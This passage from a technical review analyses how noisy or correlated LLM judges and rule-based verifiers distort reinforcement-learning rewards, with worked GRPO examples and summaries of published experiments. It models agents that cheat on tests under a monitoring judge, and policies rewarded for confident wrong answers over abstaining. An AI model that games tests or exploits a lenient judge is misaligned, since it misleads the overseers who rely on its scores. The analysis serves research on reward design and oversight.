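Rules and language models tend to err in opposite directions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how language-model judges accept incorrect solutions and rule-based checkers reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for both on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, along with rates from El Mansouri and colleagues for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained to score mathematical solutions. The last column, Youden's index, is calculated from the other two.

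| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

A rule checks whether an answer matches the key, so it rejects right answers written in an unexpected form. A language model can recognise many forms of the right answer, but it can also mistake a plausible solution for a correct one. The reward model's results show that a learned verifier isn't always lenient. It accepts an answer only if the score passes a cut-off, and a high cut-off would make it strict. The wrong answers in its test set were also artificial corruptions of solutions, which may have made them easy to reject. Cai and colleagues used a small verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, so the language-model rates may not apply to a frontier model.

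A judge can have a higher false positive rate than false negative rate and still produce more false negatives, because the counts also depend on how many responses are correct. If half of 1,000 responses are correct, the language model in the table wrongly accepts 168 and wrongly rejects 81. If 800 are correct, it wrongly accepts 67 and wrongly rejects 130. The two counts are equal when about 67% of responses are correct, so a judge's errors can change from mostly false positives to mostly false negatives as the policy improves, even if its error rates stay fixed.

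Judges that apply written criteria also seem to lean towards acceptance. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of frontier models. Gupta and Joshi give the weak judge's error rates as 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical criteria, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. For categories such as "refused" or "cheated", though, neither label corresponds to accepting an answer, so we can't tell from the results in mathematics which label a judge will overuse.

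### Why another opinion adds so little

Comparing a weak judge with a panel assumes that the panel's members don't make the same mistakes. Kohli tested that assumption with nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

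Kohli estimates that a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made their mistakes independently. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On a second set of sentence pairs, the vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%.

Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of φ,

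effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges of the same kind would help very little, because the value can never exceed 1/φ, about 2.6 here. Changing the prompts and sampling settings left the result much the same.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. Across the 51 items, 51% of the mistakes were seeing a contradiction where there was none, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictions. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so a designer who treats unanimous verdicts as certain would be wrong about one time in eleven on similar material.

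Hard items could explain some of the overlap, since all the judges tend to fail on them. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that this accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. But annotator disagreement can miss items that are easy for people and hard for every language model. The judges may also share a stricter idea of "contradiction" than the annotators had, in which case those errors would come from an unclear category rather than faulty reading.

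Errors can also cluster when a single verifier scores several answers to the same prompt, as in GRPO. Xin sampled eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a group. At that correlation, eight answers give about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent answers would. Answers to one question often take the same form, so a rule that can't parse that form fails on all of them. The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing square roots and 0.66 for intervals and coordinates, but close to zero for answers with units attached.

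Prompt difficulty may account for part of this correlation, as Xin acknowledges. If some prompts cause many errors and others almost none, the errors will cluster by prompt even if the verdicts on each prompt are independent of one another. Xin also calculated the correlation from the rules' verdicts and the answer keys, without human labels, so the figure may include answers that were simply wrong, which would also cluster by prompt.

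These verifiers were rule-based, so the number doesn't transfer to a general judge, but the clustering plausibly does. A judge that lacks the fact needed for one question lacks it for all eight answers. If it therefore rejects a correct answer, it will probably reject that answer every time the policy gives it, so sampling more answers would only produce more rejections.

### Which causes act like random error?

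Few of these causes produce truly random errors, meaning errors whose probability depends only on the true category. Sampling variation comes closest, since a judge may give the same text different labels on different runs, but even that happens more often in borderline cases. Kohli set the judges to produce their most likely output every time, so sampling variation can't explain the main results of that study.

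| Cause | Usual direction | How the errors fall |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between readings of the same text | Either | Nearly random, with more errors in borderline cases |
| Unreadable verdicts replaced by a random label | Either | Random, unless certain trajectories cause them |
| Unclear category | Depends on the judge's reading | Patterned if the judge reads it consistently, closer to random if it wavers |
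| Shortened log or hidden state | Either | Patterned by task and tool |
| Missing knowledge | Strict on hard questions, lenient on plausible mistakes | Patterned by question and by the policy's ability |
| Style and stock phrases | Mostly lenient | Patterned by wording |
| Inclusive prompt or low cut-off | Too many trajectories in the category | Patterned, concentrated on near misses |
| Answer parser | Mostly strict | Patterned by format |

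The patterned causes differ in how much control the policy has over them. The policy controls its wording and format, and in an agent's run it can also influence what gets logged. But its questions are given to it, so it can't shift toward ones the judge is unable to grade reliably. Cai and colleagues' method for correcting noisy rewards assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. The correction leaves a bias in a case they single out, where a superficial cue predicts the verdict and also affects how likely the policy is to write a given response.

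## What does a misclassification do to the expected reward?

A single mistake by the judge can change the advantage of every trajectory in a group. One group in the first section contained a correct answer, an abstention and two wrong answers, with advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. If the judge accepts one of the wrong answers, the rewards become +1, 0, +1 and −1, and the advantages become +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51. The update now reinforces the accepted wrong answer. It also penalises the abstention, although the judge classified it correctly, because the group's mean reward has risen from −0.25 to +0.25.

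Training uses many thousands of groups, so its general direction depends on the average effect of misclassifications. That average is easy to calculate if the chance of an error depends only on the true category.

### The effective reward

Let C be the confusion matrix, so that Cᵢⱼ is the probability that the judge assigns label j to a trajectory whose true category is i. If label j has a reward of rⱼ, a trajectory in category i earns on average

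effective reward of i = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ rⱼ

In matrix notation, the effective rewards are Cr. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, used such a matrix to describe faulty rewards for agents in video games and similar environments. They point out that if the true rewards can also vary by chance, nobody can distinguish a noisy source that should pay r from a faultless one that pays Cr. On average, then, a policy that learns from a noisy judge learns from a different set of rewards than the designer chose. (A designer who knows C can often undo the change by inverting the matrix.)

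### Two categories

Suppose good trajectories should earn 1 and bad ones 0. A good trajectory earns 1 unless the judge wrongly rejects it, and a bad one earns 1 only if the judge wrongly accepts it. If FN and FP are the false negative and false positive rates, the effective rewards are 1 − FN and FP. The difference between them is Youden's index, J. Cai and colleagues write this as

effective reward = FP + J × true reward

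In the first section's example, good trajectories earn 0.88 on average and bad ones 0.20, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.68. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) notes that the best policy stays the same if an error multiplies the expected rewards by a positive number and adds a constant. With two categories, random errors always change the expected rewards in this way when J is above 0. A judge that is right more than half the time in each category has a positive J, so it cannot reverse the order of the two categories.

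The constant, 0.20 here, disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Cai and colleagues prove that this subtraction leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged but scales its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, because each trajectory's own reward is part of the mean. In a group of eight, the factor is 7/8.

The factor J remains, so the reward pushes the policy less strongly. This matters if training includes a KL penalty, which J does not scale down. At J = 0.68 and without further scaling, the reward has only 68% as much weight against the penalty, so the policy will stay closer to its starting point.

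### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward for a good trajectory were 10 instead of 1, the standard deviation would also be ten times as large, and the advantages would be the same. The division doesn't cancel J, though, because the judge's errors turn some 1s into 0s and some 0s into 1s instead of reducing each reward to 68% of its size. GRPO calculates the standard deviation from the resulting mixture.

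Rad and colleagues give the average difference in advantage between good and bad trajectories as

advantage gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q))

and q is the share of trajectories that the judge rewards. The same judge, with J = 0.68, then has quite different effects depending on how often the policy already succeeds:

| Share of bad trajectories | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with J = 0.68 | Share of the gap that remains |
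|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.88 | 41% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.36 | 68% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.61 | 35% |

When nearly all trajectories are good, or nearly all are bad, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the few differences in a perfect judge's rewards. An imperfect judge adds false differences, which make the standard deviation larger, so the division magnifies the real differences less. Judge errors therefore weaken the signal most on prompts where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

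The formula treats the standard deviation σ as fixed, which is roughly right for large groups. In small groups, σ changes from one sample to the next, so the average advantage no longer depends only on the average reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by comparing errors that affect a whole group at once with errors that affect each response separately.

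In a group of eight responses with only one good one, a perfect judge would give the good response an advantage of +2.65. If the judge swaps good and bad for the whole group one time in ten, the good response's average advantage is 0.9 × 2.65 − 0.1 × 2.65 = +2.12, or 80% of its proper value. If the judge instead misclassifies each response independently with a probability of one in ten, the effective rewards are still 0.9 for a good response and 0.1 for a bad one, but the good response's advantage averaged over all patterns of errors is only +1.86, or 70% of its proper value.

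### Three categories and the decision to answer

With three categories, the errors can also shift the middle category's expected reward relative to the other two. The table below illustrates this for the question-answering model, whose rewards are +1, 0 and −1. It uses invented error rates for a fairly good judge, Judge A.

| True category | Judged correct | Judged abstaining | Judged wrong | Effective reward |
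|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.82 |
| Abstaining | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.65 |

For example, a wrong answer earns +1 with probability 0.15, 0 with probability 0.05 and −1 with probability 0.80, so its effective reward is 0.15 − 0.80 = −0.65.

If the model has a chance p of being right, an answer earns 0.82p − 0.65(1 − p) on average, and abstaining earns −0.04. Answering pays when

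p > (−0.04 + 0.65) / (0.82 + 0.65) = 0.61 / 1.47 ≈ 0.415

The model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 41.5% confident, instead of the 50% that the designer intended. The threshold is where the expected reward for abstaining falls on a scale from the expected reward for a wrong answer (0) to that for a correct one (1). With a perfect judge, abstaining is halfway. Judge A accepts some wrong answers, which brings the expected reward for a wrong answer closer to the reward for abstaining and so lowers the threshold.

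The shift from the 50% rule to the 41.5% rule lowers the true average reward only slightly. On a question where the model is 45% confident, answering loses 0.10 points on average under the designer's original rewards. If the model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the 50% rule earns a true average of 0.25 points per question and the 41.5% rule earns 0.243.

### How a wrong answer can come to beat an abstention

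Judge B, also hypothetical, treats correct answers as Judge A does but makes more mistakes on the other two categories. It labels 30% of abstentions as wrong answers, perhaps because they ramble or include a guess, and it accepts 35% of wrong answers as correct.

| True category | Judged correct | Judged abstaining | Judged wrong | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.82 |
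| Abstaining | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| Wrong | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Under Judge B, a wrong answer earns −0.25 on average and an abstention earns −0.29, so the policy with the highest expected reward never abstains, even when the model has no chance of being right. Yet Judge B classifies most responses in each category correctly. On a set with 50% correct answers, 20% abstentions and 30% wrong answers, it would be 77% accurate, compared with 88% for Judge A.

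The order reverses because Judge B's mistakes on abstentions lower the reward for abstaining, and its mistakes on wrong answers raise the reward for being wrong. Neither kind of mistake would have been enough alone. If Judge A made Judge B's mistakes only on abstentions, the threshold for answering would fall to 24%, and if it made them only on wrong answers, the threshold would fall to 20%.

The damage would not show in the judge's scores. If confidence is again spread evenly, a model that follows the 50% rule earns a true average of 0.25 points per question, but Judge B would award it only 0.13. A model that always guesses truly earns an average of 0, but Judge B would award it 0.29. A developer who looked only at the rewards would think the guessing model was more than twice as good.

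Chen and colleagues make the general point that a confusion matrix can change which policy is best. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, correct answers still earn more on average than abstentions, and abstentions more than wrong answers, if the judge is right more than two-thirds of the time in every category. To see why, let d be the judge's lowest accuracy in any category. At worst, it marks every misjudged wrong answer as correct, which gives wrong answers an expected reward of 1 − 2d, and every misjudged abstention as wrong, which gives abstentions d − 1. Abstaining still earns more if d − 1 > 1 − 2d, or d > 2/3. The same condition guarantees that a correct answer earns more than an abstention, but not that the confidence threshold for answering stays near 50%.

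Suppose the designer raises the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% sure. With Judge A, the actual threshold is 91%, close to the intended 90%. With Judge B, the heavier penalty means that abstaining once again earns more than a wrong answer, but the threshold is only 45%. With either judge, a correct answer earns just 0.18 on average, because 8% of correct answers receive the full penalty.

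Dividing by the standard deviation can weaken the reversal in small groups. In a group of two, GRPO gives the response with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however far apart the rewards are. The threshold therefore depends only on how often an answer scores above an abstention and how often it scores below. The two tables give a threshold of 43% with Judge A and 7% with Judge B, so a model trained with Judge B should still abstain when it has almost no idea of the answer. In large groups, the standard deviation barely changes from one sample to the next, and the thresholds approach those that the effective rewards imply.

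### When the behaviour is rare

Rare behaviours such as cheating raise a different problem, the low precision mentioned in the first section. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent cheats in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and that the judge flags 95% of the cheating runs and 2% of the honest ones. In 100,000 runs, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 cheating runs and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, or about 4.5%, would be correct.

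The same error rates would be perfectly adequate for a common behaviour:

| How often the agent cheats | Share of flags that are right | Groups of eight with a real case | Groups of eight with a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 84% | 57% | 14% |
| 1 run in 100 | 32% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.08% | 15% |

Precision changes with the policy, as Plesner and colleagues also observe, so successful training would move the agent down the table. When 1 run in 1,000 involves cheating, at least half the flags are right only if the judge falsely flags no more than about 1 in 1,050 honest runs.

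J, however, is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 whatever the prevalence, and it determines whether cheating earns more reward than honesty on average. Suppose an honest run passes its tests 40% of the time, a cheating run always passes, a pass earns 1 point and a flag subtracts P points. Cheating gains 0.60 points from the tests and loses 0.93P from the higher risk of a flag, assuming that the judge's errors don't depend on the test result. Honesty therefore has the higher expected reward if P is above about 0.65. If the judge caught only half of the cheating runs, J would be 0.48 and P would have to exceed 1.25.

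The effect on a single group looks much worse than you would expect from a J of 0.93. If the only reward is a penalty for being flagged and one of eight runs is flagged, that run has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has +0.38. (The −2.65 becomes −2.47 in software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size.) These advantages don't depend on whether the flag is right, or on the size of the penalty, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

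The average update is still in the right direction because the effects of false flags on honest runs cancel out. An honest run has a 2% chance of a false flag, which usually gives it an advantage of −2.65. It also has about a 14% chance of sharing a group with another run that is falsely flagged, which gives it an advantage of about +0.38. The average loss (0.02 × 2.65) and the average gain (0.14 × 0.38) are both about 0.053. A cheating run has an average advantage of about −2.4, so cheating becomes less likely over many groups.

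The false flags add a lot of noise before they cancel out. In 1,000 groups, or 8,000 runs, the agent cheats about 8 times and the judge falsely flags about 160 honest runs. Suppose half of the honest runs begin with a harmless habit, listing the files in a folder. Each false flag pushes for or against this habit at random. If the policy stayed fixed over the 1,000 groups, the advantages of the cheating runs would add up to about −19, while the random push on the file-listing habit would typically total about 17 in either direction.

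The push against cheating grows in proportion to the number of groups, but the random push on each of the agent's harmless habits grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 groups, the expected totals are about 2 against cheating and 5 or 6 for or against each habit. After 10,000 groups, they are about 190 and 55. A short training run could therefore change harmless habits more than it reduces cheating.

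A lone flag gets a larger penalty in a larger group, because its advantage is −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 in a group of eight and −3.87 in a group of sixteen. Some noise remains even with a perfect judge, because a group is a small sample of what the policy might write. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population, and calculate that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√G.

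### The assumption behind the averages

These calculations all assume random errors. Cai and colleagues split this assumption into two conditions. The error rates must be the same for every prompt and response in a category, and once the true category is known, an error must be independent of what the policy wrote. Real verifiers can violate both conditions, so Cai and colleagues treat fixed rates as averages over errors that may vary.

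Some kinds of wrong answer can earn more than abstaining even when the average wrong answer earns less. Suppose a fifth of the wrong answers are long and confident, and Judge A accepts 55% of these but only 5% of the rest. It still accepts 15% of wrong answers overall. If it also calls 5% of each kind abstentions, a long, confident wrong answer earns 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 on average, while the others earn 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85. The confusion matrix and the overall average of −0.65 are unchanged, but a long, confident wrong answer earns more than abstaining, which earns −0.04.

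The false flags in the cheating example would also stop cancelling out if they all fell on one kind of honest run. For example, the judge might misclassify every legitimate edit to a faulty test as cheating. All 160 false flags in 1,000 groups would then discourage legitimate edits, and they would outnumber the flags on real cheating by about twenty to one.

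## What does the policy learn when the errors are random?

If the chance of an error depends only on the true category, a judge with a positive J still scores good trajectories higher than bad ones on average, so training should improve the policy. Researchers have studied how quickly it improves and where the improvement stops, both mathematically and in experiments that deliberately corrupt a correct reward. Nearly all of the experiments use code or mathematics, where a response is either right or wrong.

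### How the share of bad responses changes

Rad and colleagues describe the policy's behaviour on a prompt by one number, p, the probability that its response is bad. They express p through z, an internal score for bad responses that training adjusts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

GRPO's average update to z is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average advantage of a bad response − average advantage of a good one)

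The factor p(1 − p) is there because the policy has to produce both kinds of response before training can compare them. The difference in brackets is −J/σ, the advantage gap from the previous section with its sign reversed, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A small change in z then moves p by p(1 − p) times that change, since a policy that is almost certain of its choice hardly reacts to a small change in score. Together these give

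rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, the bad share shrinks towards zero from any starting mixture. If J is 0, as with a judge that approves 90% of good responses and 90% of bad ones, there is no average movement and p only drifts with the luck of sampling. If J is below 0, the bad share grows until it reaches 100%. A policy that never produces a good response stays where it is under any judge, because training has nothing to reinforce.

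Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that it slows the policy down but doesn't change where it ends up. They estimate that a judge with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their equation implies a larger delay late in training. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time in each direction (J = 0.6) takes 2.3 times as long as a perfect judge to reduce the share of bad responses from 50% to 5%, and 3.8 times as long to reduce it from 50% to 1%. The delay grows because, with a perfect judge, σ falls towards zero once bad responses become rare, while an imperfect judge's false negatives keep it from doing so.

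The model also covers prompts with several correct approaches. The correct approach that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other correct ones, while the wrong approaches become more equal in frequency. Random errors slow this loss of variety too, but they don't prevent it as long as J is positive.

### The test on code

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests gave the correct verdict on each program, and they then flipped verdicts at random at chosen rates. They trained for 1,410 steps with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

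| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

As predicted, the policy improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. But the collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe, given that the policy gained only two or three points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer and longer responses. The software gives zero reward to any response over the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

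When the runs stopped, accuracy was still lower wherever J was lower, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what would have happened with more steps.

At J = 0.3, false positives hurt training more than false negatives do, by about eight validation problems. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite: a judge with no false negatives should finish faster. Conditions at the start of training explain the result better. When only 12.8% of programs are correct, the judge with 70% false negatives rewards about 4% of all programs, and the judge with 70% false positives rewards about 74%. Rewards that are nearly all zero have a small standard deviation, so each nonzero reward has a large effect. If every problem were equally hard, the average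 advantage gap in groups of eight would be 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives.

By the same calculation, random false positives are worse than random false negatives when the policy succeeds less than half the time, and the reverse is true when it succeeds more than half the time. None of these studies has tested the prediction for policies that mostly succeed.

### How a delay becomes a worse policy

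Real training runs have limited budgets, so slower learning can leave the developer with a worse policy. In the time that a perfect judge takes to cut the bad share from 50% to 5%, the judge with J = 0.6 cuts it only to about 13%.

A KL penalty makes the loss permanent. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus b times the KL distance from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(effective reward / b) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rad and colleagues derive the same exponential form for a single penalised update. The effective rewards of good and bad responses differ by J, so

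final odds of a good response = starting odds × exp(J / b)

If 10% of responses are good at the start, the odds of a good response are 1 to 9. With b = 0.25 and a perfect judge, the multiplier is e^4, or about 54.6, which raises the good share to 86%. With J = 0.6, the multiplier is e^2.4, or about 11, and the good share stops at 55%. Further training doesn't raise it, because the policy has already reached the best balance between the noisy reward and the penalty.

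| J | Final good share, b = 0.25 | Final good share, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 69% |
| 0.0 | 10% | 10% |
| −0.1 | 7% | 4% |

A weaker penalty can offset much of the effect of the noise. Only the ratio J/b matters, so a designer who knew that J was 0.6 could lower b from 0.25 to 0.15 and get back to 86%. But a weaker penalty also means the policy can move further from the starting model in ways the designer didn't intend.

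Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation changes these figures but not the general result. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the share of bad responses always has one stable equilibrium. It is below the starting share when J is positive, equal to it when J is 0, and above it when J is negative. Even a slight penalty stops a misleading judge from driving the share of good responses to zero.

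Large losses do occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained for a fixed number of passes through the data with a KL penalty. Independent random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The penalty may not explain the whole loss, since the set-up also left out clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

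### More than two categories

The "rate, not fate" result, that random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not which behaviour it learns, depends on having only two categories. With three, random errors can reverse the order of the effective rewards, and the policy then learns the wrong behaviour however long it trains.

Suppose the question-answering model, with its rewards of +1, 0 and −1, has a 30% chance of being right on some question. It ought to abstain, but it starts out answering 90% of the time. With b = 0.25, the exponential formula for the choice between answering and abstaining gives an answering rate of about 65% under a perfect judge, 82% under Judge A from the previous section, and 97% under Judge B. Lowering b, which weakens the penalty, would bring the policy closer to always answering under Judge B and closer to always abstaining under Judge A or a perfect judge.

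This can happen even when J is positive for every pair of categories. A designer therefore has to check that the effective rewards, calculated from the whole confusion matrix, still favour the intended behaviour. The experiments on random flips haven't tested this case, because they all rewarded the policy for being right.

### Why flipping a whole group does less harm

Two judges with the same error rates can train quite different policies if one makes its mistakes on whole groups of responses and the other on separate responses. Plesner and colleagues tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. In one condition, they flipped every test result for every response in a group. In others, they flipped one test's results across the group, all the results for one response, or individual results.

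Flipping whole groups did little damage to Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the clean run scored 0.890. The noisy runs stayed within 1 point of that at every tested rate up to 20%, and lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. The drop became substantial at 40%. These numbers are uncertain. The validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

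Flips that affected responses separately did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the final scores were:

| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean reward) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test, for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

In the last two conditions, Qwen finished 2.1 and 3.2 points below the clean run, and its best scores were 3.6 and 4.6 points below. So 10% noise on separate responses, where J is 0.8, did at least as much harm as 30% noise on whole groups, where J is 0.4. Most conditions other than whole-group flips had only one or two runs, but the general pattern was the same in both models.

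The previous section's example of a group of eight shows part of the reason. At an error rate of 10%, a lone good response kept 80% of its proper advantage under whole-group flips and 70% under separate flips. A whole-group flip only reverses the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability f, each advantage keeps 1 − 2f of its value on average. At f = 0.3 that share is 40%, and the responses keep their order on average. Separate flips scramble the comparisons within the group, so a response can rank above one that did better.

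Flipping a whole group and misjudging each response separately differ most when all the responses in a group deserve the same reward. Suppose all eight programs pass every test. Flipping the whole group changes every reward from 1 to 0, which has no effect because the rewards are still equal and every advantage is still zero. If the judge instead misjudges each program separately one time in ten, 57% of such groups contain at least one false rejection. Like the false flags in the cheating example, these rejections have effects that cancel out over many groups, but they become more common as the policy improves and more groups contain only correct programs.

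Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other judges. The noise never affected the small penalty for programs without a properly marked code block, so some of the improvement may reflect better formatting. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the policy attempted a problem, so the errors could cancel out over time, unlike those of a judge that lacks a fact.

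### A strong model and a weak one

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim of robustness in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for all four sampled answers to a randomly chosen share of the problems. With rewards flipped on 40% of the problems, J was only 0.2, but the model's score on MATH-500 still peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, the model failed to learn.

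That small gap is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. The model started at only about 5%, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning to present answers in the required form. In another run, Lv and colleagues didn't check the answers at all and instead rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". The score still peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. Since a reward that ignores correctness can produce 70%, a score of 72% doesn't prove that the policy learned much from the noisy verdicts, although the failure at 50% shows that it learned something from them.

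Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, dropped to 0% on MATH-500 when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow improvement. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning ability, noting that it did poorly even with clean rewards.

The training method may also have contributed. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that compares each response's reward with a prediction from a second network. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong and the judge marks them all correct. GRPO would make no update because the four rewards are equal, but PPO would reinforce all four answers because their rewards are far above the prediction. These effects should average out over time, but a weak model produces many groups in which every answer is wrong, so a large part of each update would be noise. No one has tested this explanation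 directly. Milder noise did little harm to Llama under GRPO. In Plesner and colleagues' single run with rewards flipped in 10% of groups, its best score was 0.651, compared with 0.658 for clean rewards.

Lv and colleagues also claim that flipping the reward for each answer independently has little effect on final performance, because it only makes correct rewards sparser. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite on coding tasks. Lv and colleagues overlook wrong answers that earn a reward, and false differences in reward between answers that deserve the same reward.

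### Random rewards that raised scores anyway

At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, so the policy shouldn't improve. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with randomly assigned rewards, compared with 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

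*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which GRPO usually uses to limit how much a token's probability can change before the policy samples again. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits only decreases for high-probability tokens, so random rewards favour whatever the policy already tends to do. This model already tended to work through mathematics by writing code, and its answers were better when it did.

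*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that Qwen had already seen MATH-500 and that random rewards helped it retrieve memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi cite its main evidence: given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On newly generated calculation problems, which Qwen can't have memorised, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement.

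Direct tests of clipping have weakened the original explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin flip as the reward and found that clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time. Performance often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, though clipping did change how varied the policy's outputs were. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that Shao and colleagues had occasional high-scoring runs without clipping, so clipping may affect training stability without being necessary for the gains.

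Some of the improvement may also be a measurement artefact. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. If a paper understates the starting score, training can appear to improve reasoning when it has mainly taught the model to cope with the test's format. Understated starting scores can't explain every difference between random rewards and other settings, since the choice of training prompts matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics, but that when it trained on ordinary chat prompts, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC, a set of competition problems.

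Memorisation is the best-supported explanation for the size of the gains on MATH-500, because the gains largely vanish on newer problems. It doesn't explain how a reward without information leads the model to produce memorised answers, which is still disputed. The finding also doesn't refute the equation of Rad and colleagues, which describes the reward's average effect when updates are small. In their own run with J = 0, a general-purpose Qwen model gained only 0.6 points on code.

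When a policy is trained with a fallible judge, a rising score doesn't prove that the judge is informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend running a control with random rewards, on more than one family of models and with test problems newer than the models. The same control would make sense for behaviour categories, though nobody in these studies has tried it. A policy that already tends to refuse, or to answer confidently, might do so more often after training even if the judge's labels were no better than chance.

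## What does the policy learn when the errors follow a pattern?

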